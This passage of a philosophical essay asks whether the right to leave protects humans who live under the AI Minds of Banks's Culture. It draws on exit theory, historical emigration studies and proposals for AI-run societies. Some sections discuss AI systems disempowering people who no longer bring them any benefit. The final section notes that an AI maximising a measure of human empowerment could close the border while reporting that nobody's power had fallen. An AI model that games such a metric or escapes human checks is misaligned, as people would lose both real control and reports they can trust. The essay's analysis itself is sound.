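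In Banks's galaxy she could use it, because there is plenty of empty space. With a ship, she could live between the stars or on a barren rock without troubling anyone. But if she lived alone on the ship for three hundred years, her life would be uncomfortably similar to that of the man in the pit. A group that built its own habitat would do much better, which is another reason it matters whether emigrants may take a factory with them.

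If she wants to join an existing society, her right to leave is only as useful as her chance of being accepted. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) treats the right of exit as depending partly on the society a person wants to enter, as well as on the group she is leaving and her own role and status. Banks doesn't tell us whom the other major civilisations admit. The Culture occasionally admits outsiders, if there seems to be a particularly good reason and Contact thinks it won't upset other interested parties nearby. If the other civilisations are equally selective, very few of the dozens she could apply to may accept a woman whose only reason for leaving is that she dislikes her Hub.

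Getting into another society may not be enough either. Ben-Porath describes the "lost boys" of a polygamous American sect, the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints. Some left voluntarily, and the sect's leader sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Outside, many were unemployed, isolated or abusing drugs, and boys still in the sect who heard about this may have become less willing to leave. Ben-Porath therefore wants the wider society to provide "entrance paths", which would offer the kind of help with work, leisure and civic life that some immigrants get. She thinks this would protect people who leave while interfering little with the groups they come from.

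Contact is well placed to help people who leave the Culture settle elsewhere. It studies other societies closely and prepares its own agents to live in them, so it could teach an emigrant the language, warn her about local customs and find her a decent landlord. It would be fairer if Contact gave as much attention to her disadvantages as it does to her advantages.

### Leaving only while the Minds allow it

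Philip Pettit often illustrates domination with a slave who has a kindly master. The slave may do as she pleases, but only because the master lets her, so Pettit considers her unfree. Suppose the master would release her if she asked. He could still refuse, and she has no right to leave until somebody can make him keep his word.

Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) gives a definition that is easier to apply. On this definition, someone is dominated to the extent that she depends on a relationship in which another party has arbitrary power over her. Power is arbitrary when no effective rules or procedures limit how its holder may use it. The harder it would be for her to leave the relationship, the more dependent she is. An employee who can walk into an equally good job tomorrow is therefore less dominated than one who can't, regardless of their employers' temperaments.

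Lovett's definition gives defenders of the Culture a reason to think that the freedom to leave reduces the Minds' domination as well as letting people escape it. But the Minds largely control how hard it is to leave. A person who wants to leave an Orbital can do so easily if the Hub calls a ship for her, but not at all if the Hub refuses and the ships agree with it. Leaving is easy because the Minds are willing to make it so, and she would be relying on their goodwill to protect her from their power.

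Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, would say goodwill can be enough. He imagines a giant who is far stronger, faster and cleverer than anyone else in his community. The giant could easily rule the others, but he dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the others are no less free because of him, since he is so unlikely to interfere with them.

The Minds are good-natured, like the giant. If the chance that they will stop a harmless person from leaving is one in a billion, it sounds odd to say that she doesn't have the option to leave. Aeroplane passengers accept worse odds of arriving without feeling that they are at anybody's mercy.

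But the giant lives in the hills, while the Minds run the transport, the communications and most of the ships. We can also estimate the risk of flying from past crashes, but the risk of a refusal depends on what the Minds want, and humans can't inspect that or do much about it if it changes. Kramer's argument is strong for someone who knows that the Minds are kind, as readers of the novels do because Banks tells them. A citizen would have to judge from the Minds' past behaviour, which was good when they had nothing to fear from people leaving.

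### Do the Minds dominate the galaxy?

The Culture would do better on independence if a rival civilisation guaranteed the right to leave and had the power to make the Minds honour it. Banks's notes don't say whether any of the few dozen major civilisations is the Culture's equal, but the novels include several rivals roughly at its level, among them the Gzilt and the Morthanveld. The Culture takes their wishes seriously, as Anaplian found when she had to give up her enhancements.

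In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), an old and powerful people called the Homomda support the Idirans for part of the war. They don't share the Idirans' religion, but they want to stop any civilisation, including the Culture, from becoming too strong. In the same novel, a Mind hides on Schar's World, a dead planet guarded by a being called a Dra'Azon, and neither the Culture nor the Idirans dares to fight its way past the guardian.

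The Sublimed, peoples who have left ordinary space for higher dimensions, are even further beyond the Minds' control, because Contact can't supervise anybody there. But Subliming has drawbacks as an escape for individuals. Most peoples Sublime together, as nearly all the Gzilt do, and those still in ordinary space know very little about what they would find if they Sublimed.

The Minds don't dominate the galaxy, so an emigrant wouldn't necessarily remain in their power wherever she went. If the Morthanveld let her live among them, they would probably keep Contact away from her, if only because they wouldn't want the Culture interfering in their territory. But they would have no obvious reason to help her leave her Orbital. The Homomda worried about the balance of power between civilisations, which doesn't depend on whether one woman can get a ship. Other civilisations might protect her once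 she arrived, but none in the novels guarantees that she can leave.

If Heath is right, these alternatives may not last. For most of history, he says, cultures spread partly because they supported effective institutions, as Rome's and Han China's did. Modern societies increasingly rely on similar institutions, mainly markets and bureaucracies, so a culture gains less and less of an advantage from its institutions. In Banks's future, machines have solved the remaining practical problems, and the culture that wins is the one that spreads best, whether or not it benefits the people who adopt it. A friend of Heath's compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand, where the descendants of any breed become indistinguishable from the other street dogs within a couple of generations.

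Heath thinks Contact is how the Culture reproduces. Contact sides with whoever shares the Culture's values, including its belief in the rights of machines, and so turns other societies into copies of the Culture. He quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* (1990) who suspects the Culture of believing that "every civilization should be run by its machines". If Heath is right, a woman who moves to a planet without Minds may find that it acquires them within her lifetime.

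Banks contradicts Heath directly. Banks writes in his notes that Contact means to help other civilisations develop their own potential, and that it designs its methods to avoid turning them into miniature Cultures or taking their best people. But this is evidence about what Contact intends, and Heath is mainly concerned with its effects. He thinks that people in the Culture sincerely believe they are just doing the right thing, and that this belief makes them better at spreading the Culture.

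The state of the galaxy is better evidence against Heath. After nine thousand years there are still dozens of major civilisations, and the Culture is thinly spread through a single galaxy. If its way of life were as contagious as he says, it should have won over more of them by now. Heath could answer that nine thousand years is short in the history of a galaxy, and that Contact mostly reshapes less advanced societies, which would explain why strong civilisations have stayed different.

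Even this limited version of Heath's argument suggests that emigrants may not escape powerlessness by leaving. In a weak society, an emigrant can live much as her neighbours do, but Contact can interfere with all of them. A strong society can keep Contact out, but its own machines or rulers may be as far above her as the Minds were.

### Three people who want to leave

Suppose three people on the same Orbital want to leave the Culture. Ilsa wants a simple life, growing her own food in a village. Corin wants to live where no Mind has power over him. Tamsin wants to take her six-year-old son to a planet whose people have a religion she has come to share.

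| Test | Ilsa (simple life) | Corin (no Mind over him) | Tamsin (with her son) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | Passes. She knows what village life is like and wants it. | Passes, though his upbringing gave him little encouragement. | She passes. Her son is too young to have a settled wish. |
| Cost | Low. She wants to give up most of what she would lose. | High, and partly imposed, because he may not take a factory or medicines. | High for her son, who loses safety and schooling that he didn't choose to give up. |
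| Destination | Good, if a village accepts her and she can farm. | Poor. Weak societies can't keep the Minds out, and strong ones may have similar rulers. | Depends on her son's prospects there and on whether he could return. |
| Independence | Fails, but she may not care. | Fails, and this was his reason for leaving. | Fails, and a Mind may also help to judge whether she is a fit parent. |

All three pass the formation test because they already want to leave. The test matters more for their neighbours, whose staying is supposed to show that they choose to live under the Minds.

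The exit reply works well for Ilsa. If she complained that the Culture had forced her into a life of luxury, we could rightly answer that she can have her village whenever she likes. The reply works badly for Corin, whose complaint is the powerlessness objection itself. His best option is probably to join others in building a habitat without a Mind, but the rule about technology makes that very difficult. If the Culture relaxed the rule for people like him, leaving would be easier for him and he would have a better place to go.

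Tamsin's case is difficult because her son has interests of his own. A Mind may help supervise a child whose parents deny him an education, but Banks doesn't say what happens if a parent plans to move to a planet without schools. A Hub that helped stop Tamsin from taking her son would be doing what human courts do when they forbid a parent to take a child abroad, and few people would call her a prisoner for that reason. But a Mind would then have some say over whether she could leave with him, and most parents wouldn't leave without their child.

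The Culture could let them go and send Contact to rescue the boy if things went badly. Ben-Porath gives an example of such a rescue. After allegations of forced marriage, child abuse and rape, the Texas authorities removed 439 children and young women from the ranch of the sect the lost boys came from. She thinks the intervention was crude, and some of the young women had said they didn't want it. She would prefer policies on leaving and entering to focus on adults. McAvoy similarly argues that a state that has to accommodate an insular group should make entry easier for children who later choose to leave.

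For Tamsin's son, this could mean a guaranteed place on an Orbital when he grows up, with teachers to help him catch up and a promise that his mother couldn't give the place away. This would take almost none of the Culture's resources. But somebody would have to make sure he knew about the offer, and his mother's new neighbours might not want him to.

### Would every existing state fail too?

A defender of the Culture can object that no real country would pass these tests. Norway, for example, teaches its children in Norwegian and tells them they are fortunate. Its emigrants give up good hospitals, and most other countries would not let them settle freely. Its government could in principle close the airports. If Norway fails, the standard may be too high to tell us anything about the Culture.

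Norway would fail in some respects, and the Culture does better on lifelong education and free transport. But the defence of Norway's government doesn't depend on emigration. Norwegians can vote the government out, take it to court, or start a party to replace it, and those who can't get a visa for anywhere else still have these powers. Anyone who makes the exit reply has conceded, at least for the sake of argument, that the Culture's humans have no comparable power, so the freedom to leave has to justify the arrangement by itself. A human government that offered its subjects free flights abroad instead of elections would face the same questions about schooling, costs, visas and who controls the border.

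The freedom to leave Norway also depends less on its government than the objection suggests. To keep people in, the government would need the cooperation of judges, pilots, border guards and clerks, and some of them would refuse or ignore people leaving. Most of Norway's neighbours would object too. A Hub runs its Orbital's transport itself, but it would still need visiting ships to refuse passengers, and other Minds might well be appalled and send a ship of their own. That safeguard would be real, but it would depend entirely on Minds.

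The defender might answer that people in the Culture can also vote. If the votes bind the Hub, this could be a good answer to the powerlessness objection, but it would rely on voice, meaning people's say in decisions. The defender would then no longer need to claim that people can leave.

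## Whether the threat of leaving restrains those in power

A defender of the Culture could argue that the freedom to leave gives Minds a reason to treat people well, much as the risk of losing customers gives a restaurant owner a reason to serve good food. A Mind that treated its residents badly would soon have nobody left to look after. This version of the exit reply is about incentives and doesn't depend on anyone's consent. It mainly addresses the complaint about unchecked will, because a Mind that has to keep its residents has a reason besides its own kindness to treat them well.

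### Hirschman on exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by a firm, a club or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. When people leave, the organisation loses money or members but doesn't learn much about what went wrong. People who use voice can explain the problem, but this takes more effort and managers can ignore them. People who feel loyal tend to put off leaving, which gives voice time to work.

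Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways didn't improve when lorries were taking their long-distance trade, even in groundnuts, which had to travel hundreds of miles to the ports. He thought losing customers hardly troubled the managers, because the state would cover the deficit. Competition had also drawn away the customers who cared most about good service and would have complained the most.

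Something similar could happen on an Orbital. A Hub has no revenue to lose, and the people who leave are probably among the most discontented. Suppose a thousand residents would campaign to limit the Hub's power, and nine hundred of them emigrate. The Orbital will look more contented afterwards, although the Hub has changed nothing. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had encouraged their opponents to go into exile. Nothing in Banks suggests that the Minds let people go to be rid of them, but the campaign would be just as weak whatever their motive.

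### Nozick's competing worlds

Robert Nozick expected more from free movement. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he supposes that anyone can create a world by imagining it, that the people in it can do the same, and that everyone can move to whichever world they prefer. He then asks which worlds would last. A world with a tyrant wouldn't, because his subjects could imagine the same world without him and move to it. A world in which one member took more than she added wouldn't last either, since the others would do better without her. But they couldn't give her much less than she added, because people in another world would gain by offering her more. In a world that lasts, each person gets roughly what her presence is worth to the rest.

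Nozick knew that real communities would differ from his model. Moving takes effort and resources, people have to find out what other places are like, and some communities would try to keep their members from knowing. These are smaller problems in the Culture than on Earth. The bigger problem is that the model offers little to people who don't contribute much.

Suppose a Mind and ten humans share a habitat. The Mind makes 1,000 units of whatever they all want, and each human makes one. If a human leaves, the others lose one unit, but if the Mind leaves, the humans lose 1,000. The freedom to leave therefore lets the Mind demand 1,000 units and each human demand one, which she could make without the Mind. Humans in the Culture get vastly more than that. Their freedom to leave can't explain the difference, so it must come from the Minds' generosity or from something humans contribute besides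 production.

### How much worse life can get before people leave

Suppose a woman's life on an Orbital is worth 100 to her. The best life she could have outside the Culture is worth 40, but moving would take away 10, leaving her with 30. Her life on the Orbital could therefore get worse by up to 70 before she would be better off leaving. In general, the most a ruler can worsen someone's life without making it better for them to leave is the value of their life inside, minus the value of their best life outside, plus what they would lose by moving.

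| Situation | Value of leaving, after the cost of moving | How much worse life inside can get |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 − 10 = 30 | 70 |
| Moving is free | 40 − 0 = 40 | 60 |
| The best life outside rises to 80 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 30 |
| Life inside rises to 200 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 170 |
| She can move to a similar Orbital at a cost of 2 | 100 − 2 = 98 | 2 |

Free transport, which defenders of the Culture often mention, does little to strengthen the threat of leaving. The gap between life inside and life outside matters far more, and the Culture widens that gap by being such a good place to live. If the Minds doubled the value of a resident's life, they could do more than twice as much harm to her before she would leave. A kind Mind would never do that harm, but in that case she is protected by its kindness rather than by the threat of her leaving.

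The Hub's decision depends on what it loses if she leaves. Suppose it would gain 5 in saved trouble by making her life worse by more than 70. If it would lose 50 in work or taxes when she left, it will stop before she leaves. If it would lose nothing, it can take the 5 and let her go. If it also saves 3 by no longer looking after her, it gains 8 in total. A ruler who loses nothing when people leave isn't deterred even after they start leaving.

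Human rulers also rarely know how close each subject is to leaving. They have to make rules for large groups, so the people most ready to leave protect their neighbours as well as themselves. A landlord who cuts the heating to a whole building will lose the tenants who have somewhere else to live. A Hub that can talk to every resident individually could find out who was about to leave and treat only those residents a little better.

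### Landowners who needed labourers

Between 1860 and 1920, about 1.3 million Swedes emigrated, mostly to the United States. That was a quarter of Sweden's average population over the period. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) studied how this emigration affected politics in the places people left. Simply comparing places with more and less emigration wouldn't isolate its effect, because a harsh landlord might both drive people to America and keep unions out. They needed a cause of emigration that had no other effect on local politics.

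The study used frost to estimate how emigration affected politics. Unusual cold in the 1860s ruined harvests and set off the first wave of emigration. For each of roughly 2,400 municipalities, the study counted the growing-season months from 1864 to 1867 with abnormally many frosty days. It combined this count with the distance to Gothenburg or Malmö, the two ports that handled more than 95 per cent of emigrants. Frost might have changed politics directly by making people poor, and living near a port might also have had a direct effect, so the study controlled for both. This left the extra emigration that a bad frost caused where a port was close. Emigrants then sent letters and prepaid tickets home, and places that lost many people in the 1860s went on losing them for decades.

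On these estimates, a municipality that doubled its emigration over thirty years had 2.3 percentage points more of its people in the labour movement (the unions and the Social Democratic Party), enough to move an average municipality to the 90th percentile. Ten per cent more emigration raised turnout in national elections by about 0.8 points and the left's share of the vote by 1.2. Doubling emigration also raised local welfare spending in 1919 by about 40 per cent of the average. Spending was already higher in 1918, when local voting rules could give a rich man's vote up to forty times the normal weight. The people who controlled the money may therefore have been making concessions, though Karadja and Prawitz can't rule out other explanations.

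Rich Swedes had good reason to make concessions. Landowners feared a shortage of labourers, and others worried about losing young men who could be conscripted. Members of parliament repeatedly proposed restrictions on emigration, but none became law. In its 21-volume report of 1913, a public commission on how to end the exodus recommended improving ordinary people's lives instead of restricting emigration. The unions understood their advantage, and in Stockholm they ran English courses and helped members to emigrate, so a man who risked his job by joining a union had somewhere to go if he lost it.

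In the town of Ljusne, the main employer owned every building and banned political and union activity among his workers. After a clash with the local Social Democrats in 1906, the company fired the leaders, and the police threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated. National newspapers covered the story, badly damaging the reputation of the owner, a count who sat in parliament. When the plant shut the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers, but the workers who stayed did not get a union.

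The statistical results are in dispute. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment on the version that Karadja and Prawitz (2019) published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) argues that they did not control for migration within Sweden and other confounding factors, and that they measured emigration badly. He also thinks the frost measure predicts emigration too weakly to be useful. He reports that correcting any one of these problems makes the link between emigration and politics disappear. If he is right, the study does not show that departures changed Swedish politics. The debates, the commission and the English courses would still show that employers feared losing workers and that unions tried to exploit that fear, but this is weaker evidence that the threat of leaving worked.

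### Who gains when a kibbutz has to keep its members

A kibbutz is an Israeli community whose members traditionally pooled their income and shared it equally. Equal sharing gives members who could earn a lot elsewhere a reason to leave. Suppose one member could earn 150 outside and another could earn 50, and each produces as much inside as they could earn outside. Equal shares give each of them 100, so the first member is tempted to leave. If the kibbutz also owns property that yields 50 for each of them, both get 150 and she gains no income by leaving. If the property yields only 20 each, both get 120. To keep her, the kibbutz has to pay her 150, which leaves 90 for the other member.

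Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, built a more careful model on this idea and tested it on a financial crisis. In the late 1980s, a government anti-inflation programme left many kibbutzim unexpectedly poorer, some far more than others, and new rules stopped them from borrowing from one another. More than a fifth of members left between 1983 and 1995. Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. A kibbutz's socialist convictions also helped keep it equal, but they explained less than its wealth did and had no important effect on how many people left.

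The people who left tended to be those the kibbutz most needed to keep. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* reports that they were better educated than those who stayed. Many of the others stayed because leaving meant losing their share of the common property. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that "you can take your brain with you", but not your house or your share of the swimming pool. By 2004 only about 15 per cent of kibbutzim still shared everything equally, and most of the rest let members keep part of what they earned.

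The threat of leaving seems to have worked here, because communities that needed their most productive members changed the rules to favour them. But it did nothing for members who earned less than average, who had the weakest threat to make and lost the most when equal sharing ended. Every human on an Orbital is like those lower earners, and the Hub Mind is like a member who could earn far more elsewhere. So if anyone in the Culture could win concessions by threatening to leave, it would be the Minds.

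### East Germany closes its border and loses control of it

A ruler who needs people may also try to stop them from leaving. Around three million people left East Germany for the West before 1961, many of them young and skilled, and the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in.

Hirschman argued in a 1993 essay that for most of East Germany's history exit had weakened voice, as it had on the Nigerian railways. Discontented people went west, or hoped to, and the government forced out some of its best-known critics. But in 1989 exit and voice began to reinforce each other. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left within weeks. Others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying. About 70,000 people marched there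 on 9 October, the security forces held back, and a month later the Wall opened.

Hirschman thought that such a public exodus had shaken people who had been loyal or passive until then, and had driven some of them to protest. This is one economist's reading of one revolution, without a comparison group, and other things changed that year too, including Moscow's willingness to send tanks. But the government plainly needed the people it was losing, such as nurses and engineers. It also needed police who would obey an order to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. A Hub doesn't depend on humans for labor or policing.

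The exodus made the people who stayed think again, and that effect doesn't depend on anybody's labour. If millions suddenly left an Orbital, their neighbours might think again too. They would then have to act on what they thought, and whether they could change anything would depend on their voice.

### Rulers who need nobody

The landowners, the kibbutzim and the East German government all needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of need explains much of why institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but a state also needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It educates children partly to make its economy productive, and it can't antagonise its army too much when the soldiers come from the population it rules. The paper points to rentier states, which live largely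 on oil or similar income and can listen less to their citizens.

They argue that if AI systems did the work, produced the tax revenue and handled the policing, governments would lose many of these reasons to look after people. This could happen without anyone planning it, and elections might continue throughout. Sharing out the wealth wouldn't solve the problem, because people who had lost their economic power over the state would depend on it for payments, which would give it power over them. The Culture is close to the extreme case. Everyone lives on what automatic factories provide, nobody pays tax, and no Mind needs humans to carry out its orders.

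The argument removes one reason for confidence that the Minds won't neglect humans, but it doesn't imply that they will. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Perhaps the Minds similarly respect humans out of habits that go back to the Culture's early days, when both were struggling to survive in space. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about institutions that compete for scarce resources and drift away from what people want, but the Minds have plenty of everything, and Banks gives them a wish to be kind.

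Being needed does not guarantee good treatment either. Plantation owners hunted down runaway slaves because they needed their labour. A ruler's need for people protects them only if they can also leave. Swedish labourers were needed and could leave, whereas East Germans before 1989 were needed but mostly could not. Humans in the Culture can usually leave, but the Minds do not need them.

### Company and reputation

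A defender can answer that the Minds lose something when people leave. They enjoy human company, and though a Contact ship could fly without a crew, having one enriches its life and offers some distraction on dull journeys. Minds also judge one another partly by how well they treat those in their care, and Hubs generally come from among the ship Minds with the best reputations. If residents left a Hub in large numbers, it would be humiliated in front of its peers. If the Hub lost 20 in company and standing when the woman left, it would no longer drive her out to save itself 5.

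This probably describes how most Minds in the novels would behave, and the count at Ljusne shows that departures can shame the powerful outside fiction as well. The other half of the answer, that Minds would miss the company of those who left, is weaker. A ship with a crew of a few hundred might miss each of them, but if a million people left an Orbital of fifty billion, the Hub would lose only 0.002 per cent of its company. If being good company protects people, dull people are also less safe than amusing ones. Banks's Minds don't seem to treat dull people any worse, which suggests that they have better reasons for looking after them.

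Reputation restrains a Hub most when residents can compare it with others. As the last row of the table shows, a resident who can move to a similar Orbital at a cost of 2 will put up with very little from her own Hub. If one Hub turned rude or neglectful, its residents could move somewhere nicer within weeks, and every Mind in the region would know why. This does restrain a Hub that behaves worse than its neighbours, but it doesn't reduce the power that every Hub has.

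The Minds also decide for themselves what counts as good treatment. If they all believed that humans were happiest deciding only small matters, a Hub that kept the large ones to itself would have nothing to be ashamed of. Nor does disapproval always stop a Mind from doing what the others condemn. In *Excession*, other Minds shun the *Grey Area* for reading people's minds without permission, which breaks one of the Culture's strongest taboos. The ship goes on doing it, and some Minds still use it to carry Genar-Hofoen. A wife in a village where the other husbands despise wife-beaters is much safer than one in a village where they don't, but her safety still depends on what the husbands think of one another.

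### Votes and short levers

People who stay in the Culture can vote. When a question concerns only part of a habitat, every human or machine who can reasonably claim to be affected has a vote. Banks thinks individuals have the most influence before the vote, when they argue on the information network. He tells aspiring politicians that the levers of power are extremely widely distributed and "very short".

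This is partly good news for most citizens, because nobody can seize power long enough to rule the rest. Banks says that one of the few rules the Culture follows with any exactness is that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have. This would keep out a would-be emperor. But a woman who wants to limit her Hub's power has to want some power herself, at least enough to run a campaign, so the rule would also reduce her access to it. The rule is also hard to apply to the Minds, who have the most power, unless they want it least.

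People with little power individually can have a lot together. A Hub has one vote and its residents have billions, but they rely on the Hub to carry out most of what they decide. In Sweden, a worker whose employer ignored him could strike or emigrate, and the employer would lose his labor either way. Residents whose Hub ignored a vote could also strike, but this would disrupt little because the Hub does not need their labor.

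The best evidence that votes bind the Minds would be a vote whose result they opposed but carried out anyway. The vote on the Idiran War was about something important, but Banks doesn't say in his essay which side the Minds preferred. His examples of what ships' passengers ask for are a detour to watch a supernova and more parkland on board. People can care a good deal about parkland, but a ship gives up very little by granting it.

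Banks also describes a way for people to change the Culture without a vote. If it treated one sex better, more and more people would change to that sex, and the imbalance would create pressure for equality. If most people chose to spend most of their time drugged, the Culture would know that something was badly wrong with ordinary life, and "one would hope" that it would respond. These are forms of exit too, but the people who take them remain in the Culture and can still argue and vote.

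The same test could in principle show whether it is better to be a Mind than a human. A few eccentrics in the Culture have turned themselves into drones or even Minds. If a third of an Orbital's residents asked to do the same, their Hub would learn a lot about how they felt, but most humans and machines consider such a request rude.

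## Proposals for AI-run societies that let people leave

If the Minds lose little when people leave, people can leave only as long as someone with enough power wants them to be able to. Banks could write the Minds as willing, but anyone who describes another world under powerful AI has to say who would guarantee the right to leave, by having the power to make others honour it, and from whom people would need protection.

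### Tegmark's sectors

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, imagines a "benevolent dictator", a single superintelligent AI that runs Earth and tries to make humans flourish. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists it as one of the book's twelve futures. It is among the closest to the Culture. The AI has ended poverty and disease. Everyone wears a bracelet or an implant that lets the AI watch, punish, sedate or execute them, and most people think this is a good thing.

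The AI has divided Earth into sectors for different tastes. Some are for learning, art, parties or games, some enforce the rules of a particular religion, and in one people grow their own food without risk of famine. Travel is so fast that someone can study physics all week and spend the weekend in the party sector. Some parents dread their children leaving, but the AI teaches every child that other sectors exist and that they may move there, which is more than Banks says the Culture does.

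Each sector has its own rules, and the AI carries out all punishments. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose permanent banishment instead of the punishment. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them leave instead, but they will never see their old friends again unless those friends leave too. Brian Barry would call this loss an external cost, and the AI that lets the women leave also imposes it.

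The universal rules ban harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, even in a sector whose residents pride themselves on having no local rules. The AI also controls the size of the population. Some people wish that humans had more say in shaping their society, but they keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. They can move to any sector, but they could not safely voice this wish in any of them.

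Tegmark says that people are "initially" free to move. He probably means that they can lose this freedom by breaking rules, since one sector is a prison, but nobody could stop the AI from restricting movement for some other reason. He also says that anyone who suffers does so by free choice. That may be true of someone who hates the party sector and stays there, but a person who suffers from having no say in how the world is run would not be helped by moving to another sector.

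### Alexander's Archipelago

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a guarantor that does much less. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, radical free-marketeers another, and people who want to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave out open boxes of doughnuts. The guarantor is a central government called UniGov, whose army stops communities from invading one another, damaging one another's climate or broadcasting to people who don't want to listen. Alexander notes the resemblance to Nozick's utopia.

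UniGov's most important job is protecting children. Suppose a couple in the Christian community have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she wants to leave, she can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov burns the city down. Because a child may not know that she can leave, or may feel too guilty to ask, every child must take a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them. The first place listed in the class is always the capital, which UniGov governs directly and which admits anyone.

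These terms are better than the Culture's because somebody tells the daughter about her options, her ticket is free, and at least one place has to take her. Alexander still doubts that exit rights change much in practice. He notes that few Americans move to Canada or even another state for its policies, because they have jobs, friends and family where they are. He hopes that oppressors will relent when their workers leave for a better factory nearby, but losing workers puts pressure only on oppressors who need them.

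UniGov appears to be a human government funded by the communities. Suppose there are a hundred equally strong communities, and UniGov's army is as strong as ten of them. It could defeat any single community that holds someone captive. But if it tried to stop everyone from leaving, fifty communities acting together could defeat it, and some of its own soldiers might refuse to help.

An AI in UniGov's place would need neither taxes nor soldiers, and it might be stronger than all hundred communities combined. Village elders might bribe or frighten a lonely official at the embassy, but they could hardly do this to a superintelligence, which could also hear every child who asked to leave. However, every child would learn about the alternatives from the same AI, and nobody could make it add something it had left out. The wizard in Alexander's story already has this kind of power. He could smite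 warmongers himself, and the communities govern themselves because he doesn't want to rule them.

### Zones without intelligent machines

Another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "libertarian utopia", divides land among communities with different attitudes to AI. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, humans and machines share the mixed zones, and the human-only zones ban enhanced people and any machine at least as intelligent as a human. The human-only zones exist because the AIs protect everyone's private property, and groups of humans agreed early on never to sell land in their zones to non-humans. People there live much as we do now, but with far less poverty and disease.

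Corin, who wanted to leave his Orbital for a place where no Mind had power over him, would probably choose a human-only zone. No AI would run his transport or look after his health there. But his neighbours' title to their land would still depend on the AIs, since nobody else could challenge the AIs. The AIs protect only property, and Tegmark says that people in the human-only and mixed zones may end up in squalor or indentured servitude. If Corin's neighbours refused to let him go, no body like UniGov would send him a ticket out.

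### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) goes further and proposes giving each person a separate world. Even if we could find out exactly what each person values, he thinks we probably couldn't merge everyone's values into one set for an AI to serve without sacrificing some people's interests. Instead, superintelligent AI would run a simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to suit her. She might live there as a software copy of herself, or robots might look after her body while she experiences the simulation.

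She could visit other people's universes or share one with them. A shared universe would suit everyone in it slightly less well, so Yampolskiy wants people who share to have a "divorce" option. Leaving is easier here than in any of the other proposals, because no host has to accept her and the AI can always make another universe.

A divorce would free a person from the people she lived with, but not from the AI. Yampolskiy suggests that a superintelligence might serve as the "operating system" of the physical world and divide resources among the simulations. He lists this among the proposal's problems and leaves the security of the computers to future work. He expects the physical world to be easier to secure once most people are no longer in it. That would remove some saboteurs, but also most of the people who might notice the AI doing something wrong.

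Yampolskiy also thinks it would probably be best if people forgot they were in a simulation, so that they didn't come to feel that nothing around them was real. But someone who has forgotten this can't ask to leave. He does propose showing people recordings of themselves from outside and asking what they think, which might give them a chance to object, but only when the AI woke them.

One advantage he claims is that a failure of the AI would harm only the simulated universe and those inside it. This is reassuring if one universe in a billion goes wrong, but if everyone lives in a simulation, a failure of the operating system would affect them all. Even someone who ruled a galaxy in her own universe would have no way to keep the electricity on.

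### An AI that tries to give people power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an AI that tries to increase people's power rather than their happiness. The paper doesn't discuss emigration, but its formulas are exact enough to work out how such an AI would value it.

The AI doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of possible goals, and estimates how likely a person would be to attain each one if she had it, given how she, other people and the AI would behave. Goals that would take longer count for less. If C(g) is her discounted chance of attaining goal g, her power in bits is

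I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals. The number ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than gambles, and Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. A person who is certain to attain whichever of k separate goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power, so doubling her options adds one bit.

The AI combines everyone's power at a given moment into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ is positive. People with little power affect P the most. If ξ is 2, for example, and four people have one bit each, no gain for three of them can make up for taking the fourth person's only bit. The AI's objective is the long-term version:

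L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

Pₜ is everyone's combined power t steps from now, and E averages over the ways the future might go. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later times less weight, while the positive numbers η and ρ make the AI avoid uncertainty and periods of low power. The AI favours actions that raise L but doesn't always pick the one with the highest score, because L may have missed something important.

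Suppose a woman can choose any of four kinds of life on her Orbital and be sure of getting it. If we ignore delays and set ζ to 2, the option to leave would affect her power as follows.

| What she can do | Sum of squared chances | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| Live any of four lives on the Orbital | 4 | 2 bits |
| Also leave for any of four new lives, with certainty | 8 | 3 bits |
| Also leave for any of four new lives, succeeding half the time | 5 | 2.32 bits |
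| Also leave, but only for lives she could have at home | 4 | 2 bits |
| Not leave, but live any of eight lives on the Orbital | 8 | 3 bits |

So an option to leave raises her power if it gives her a chance to do something she couldn't do at home. But the last row has the same score as the second, because the measure counts how many goals she can attain and how reliably, not which goals they are. The AI could therefore close the border, provide four new kinds of life on the Orbital, and report that her power had not fallen.

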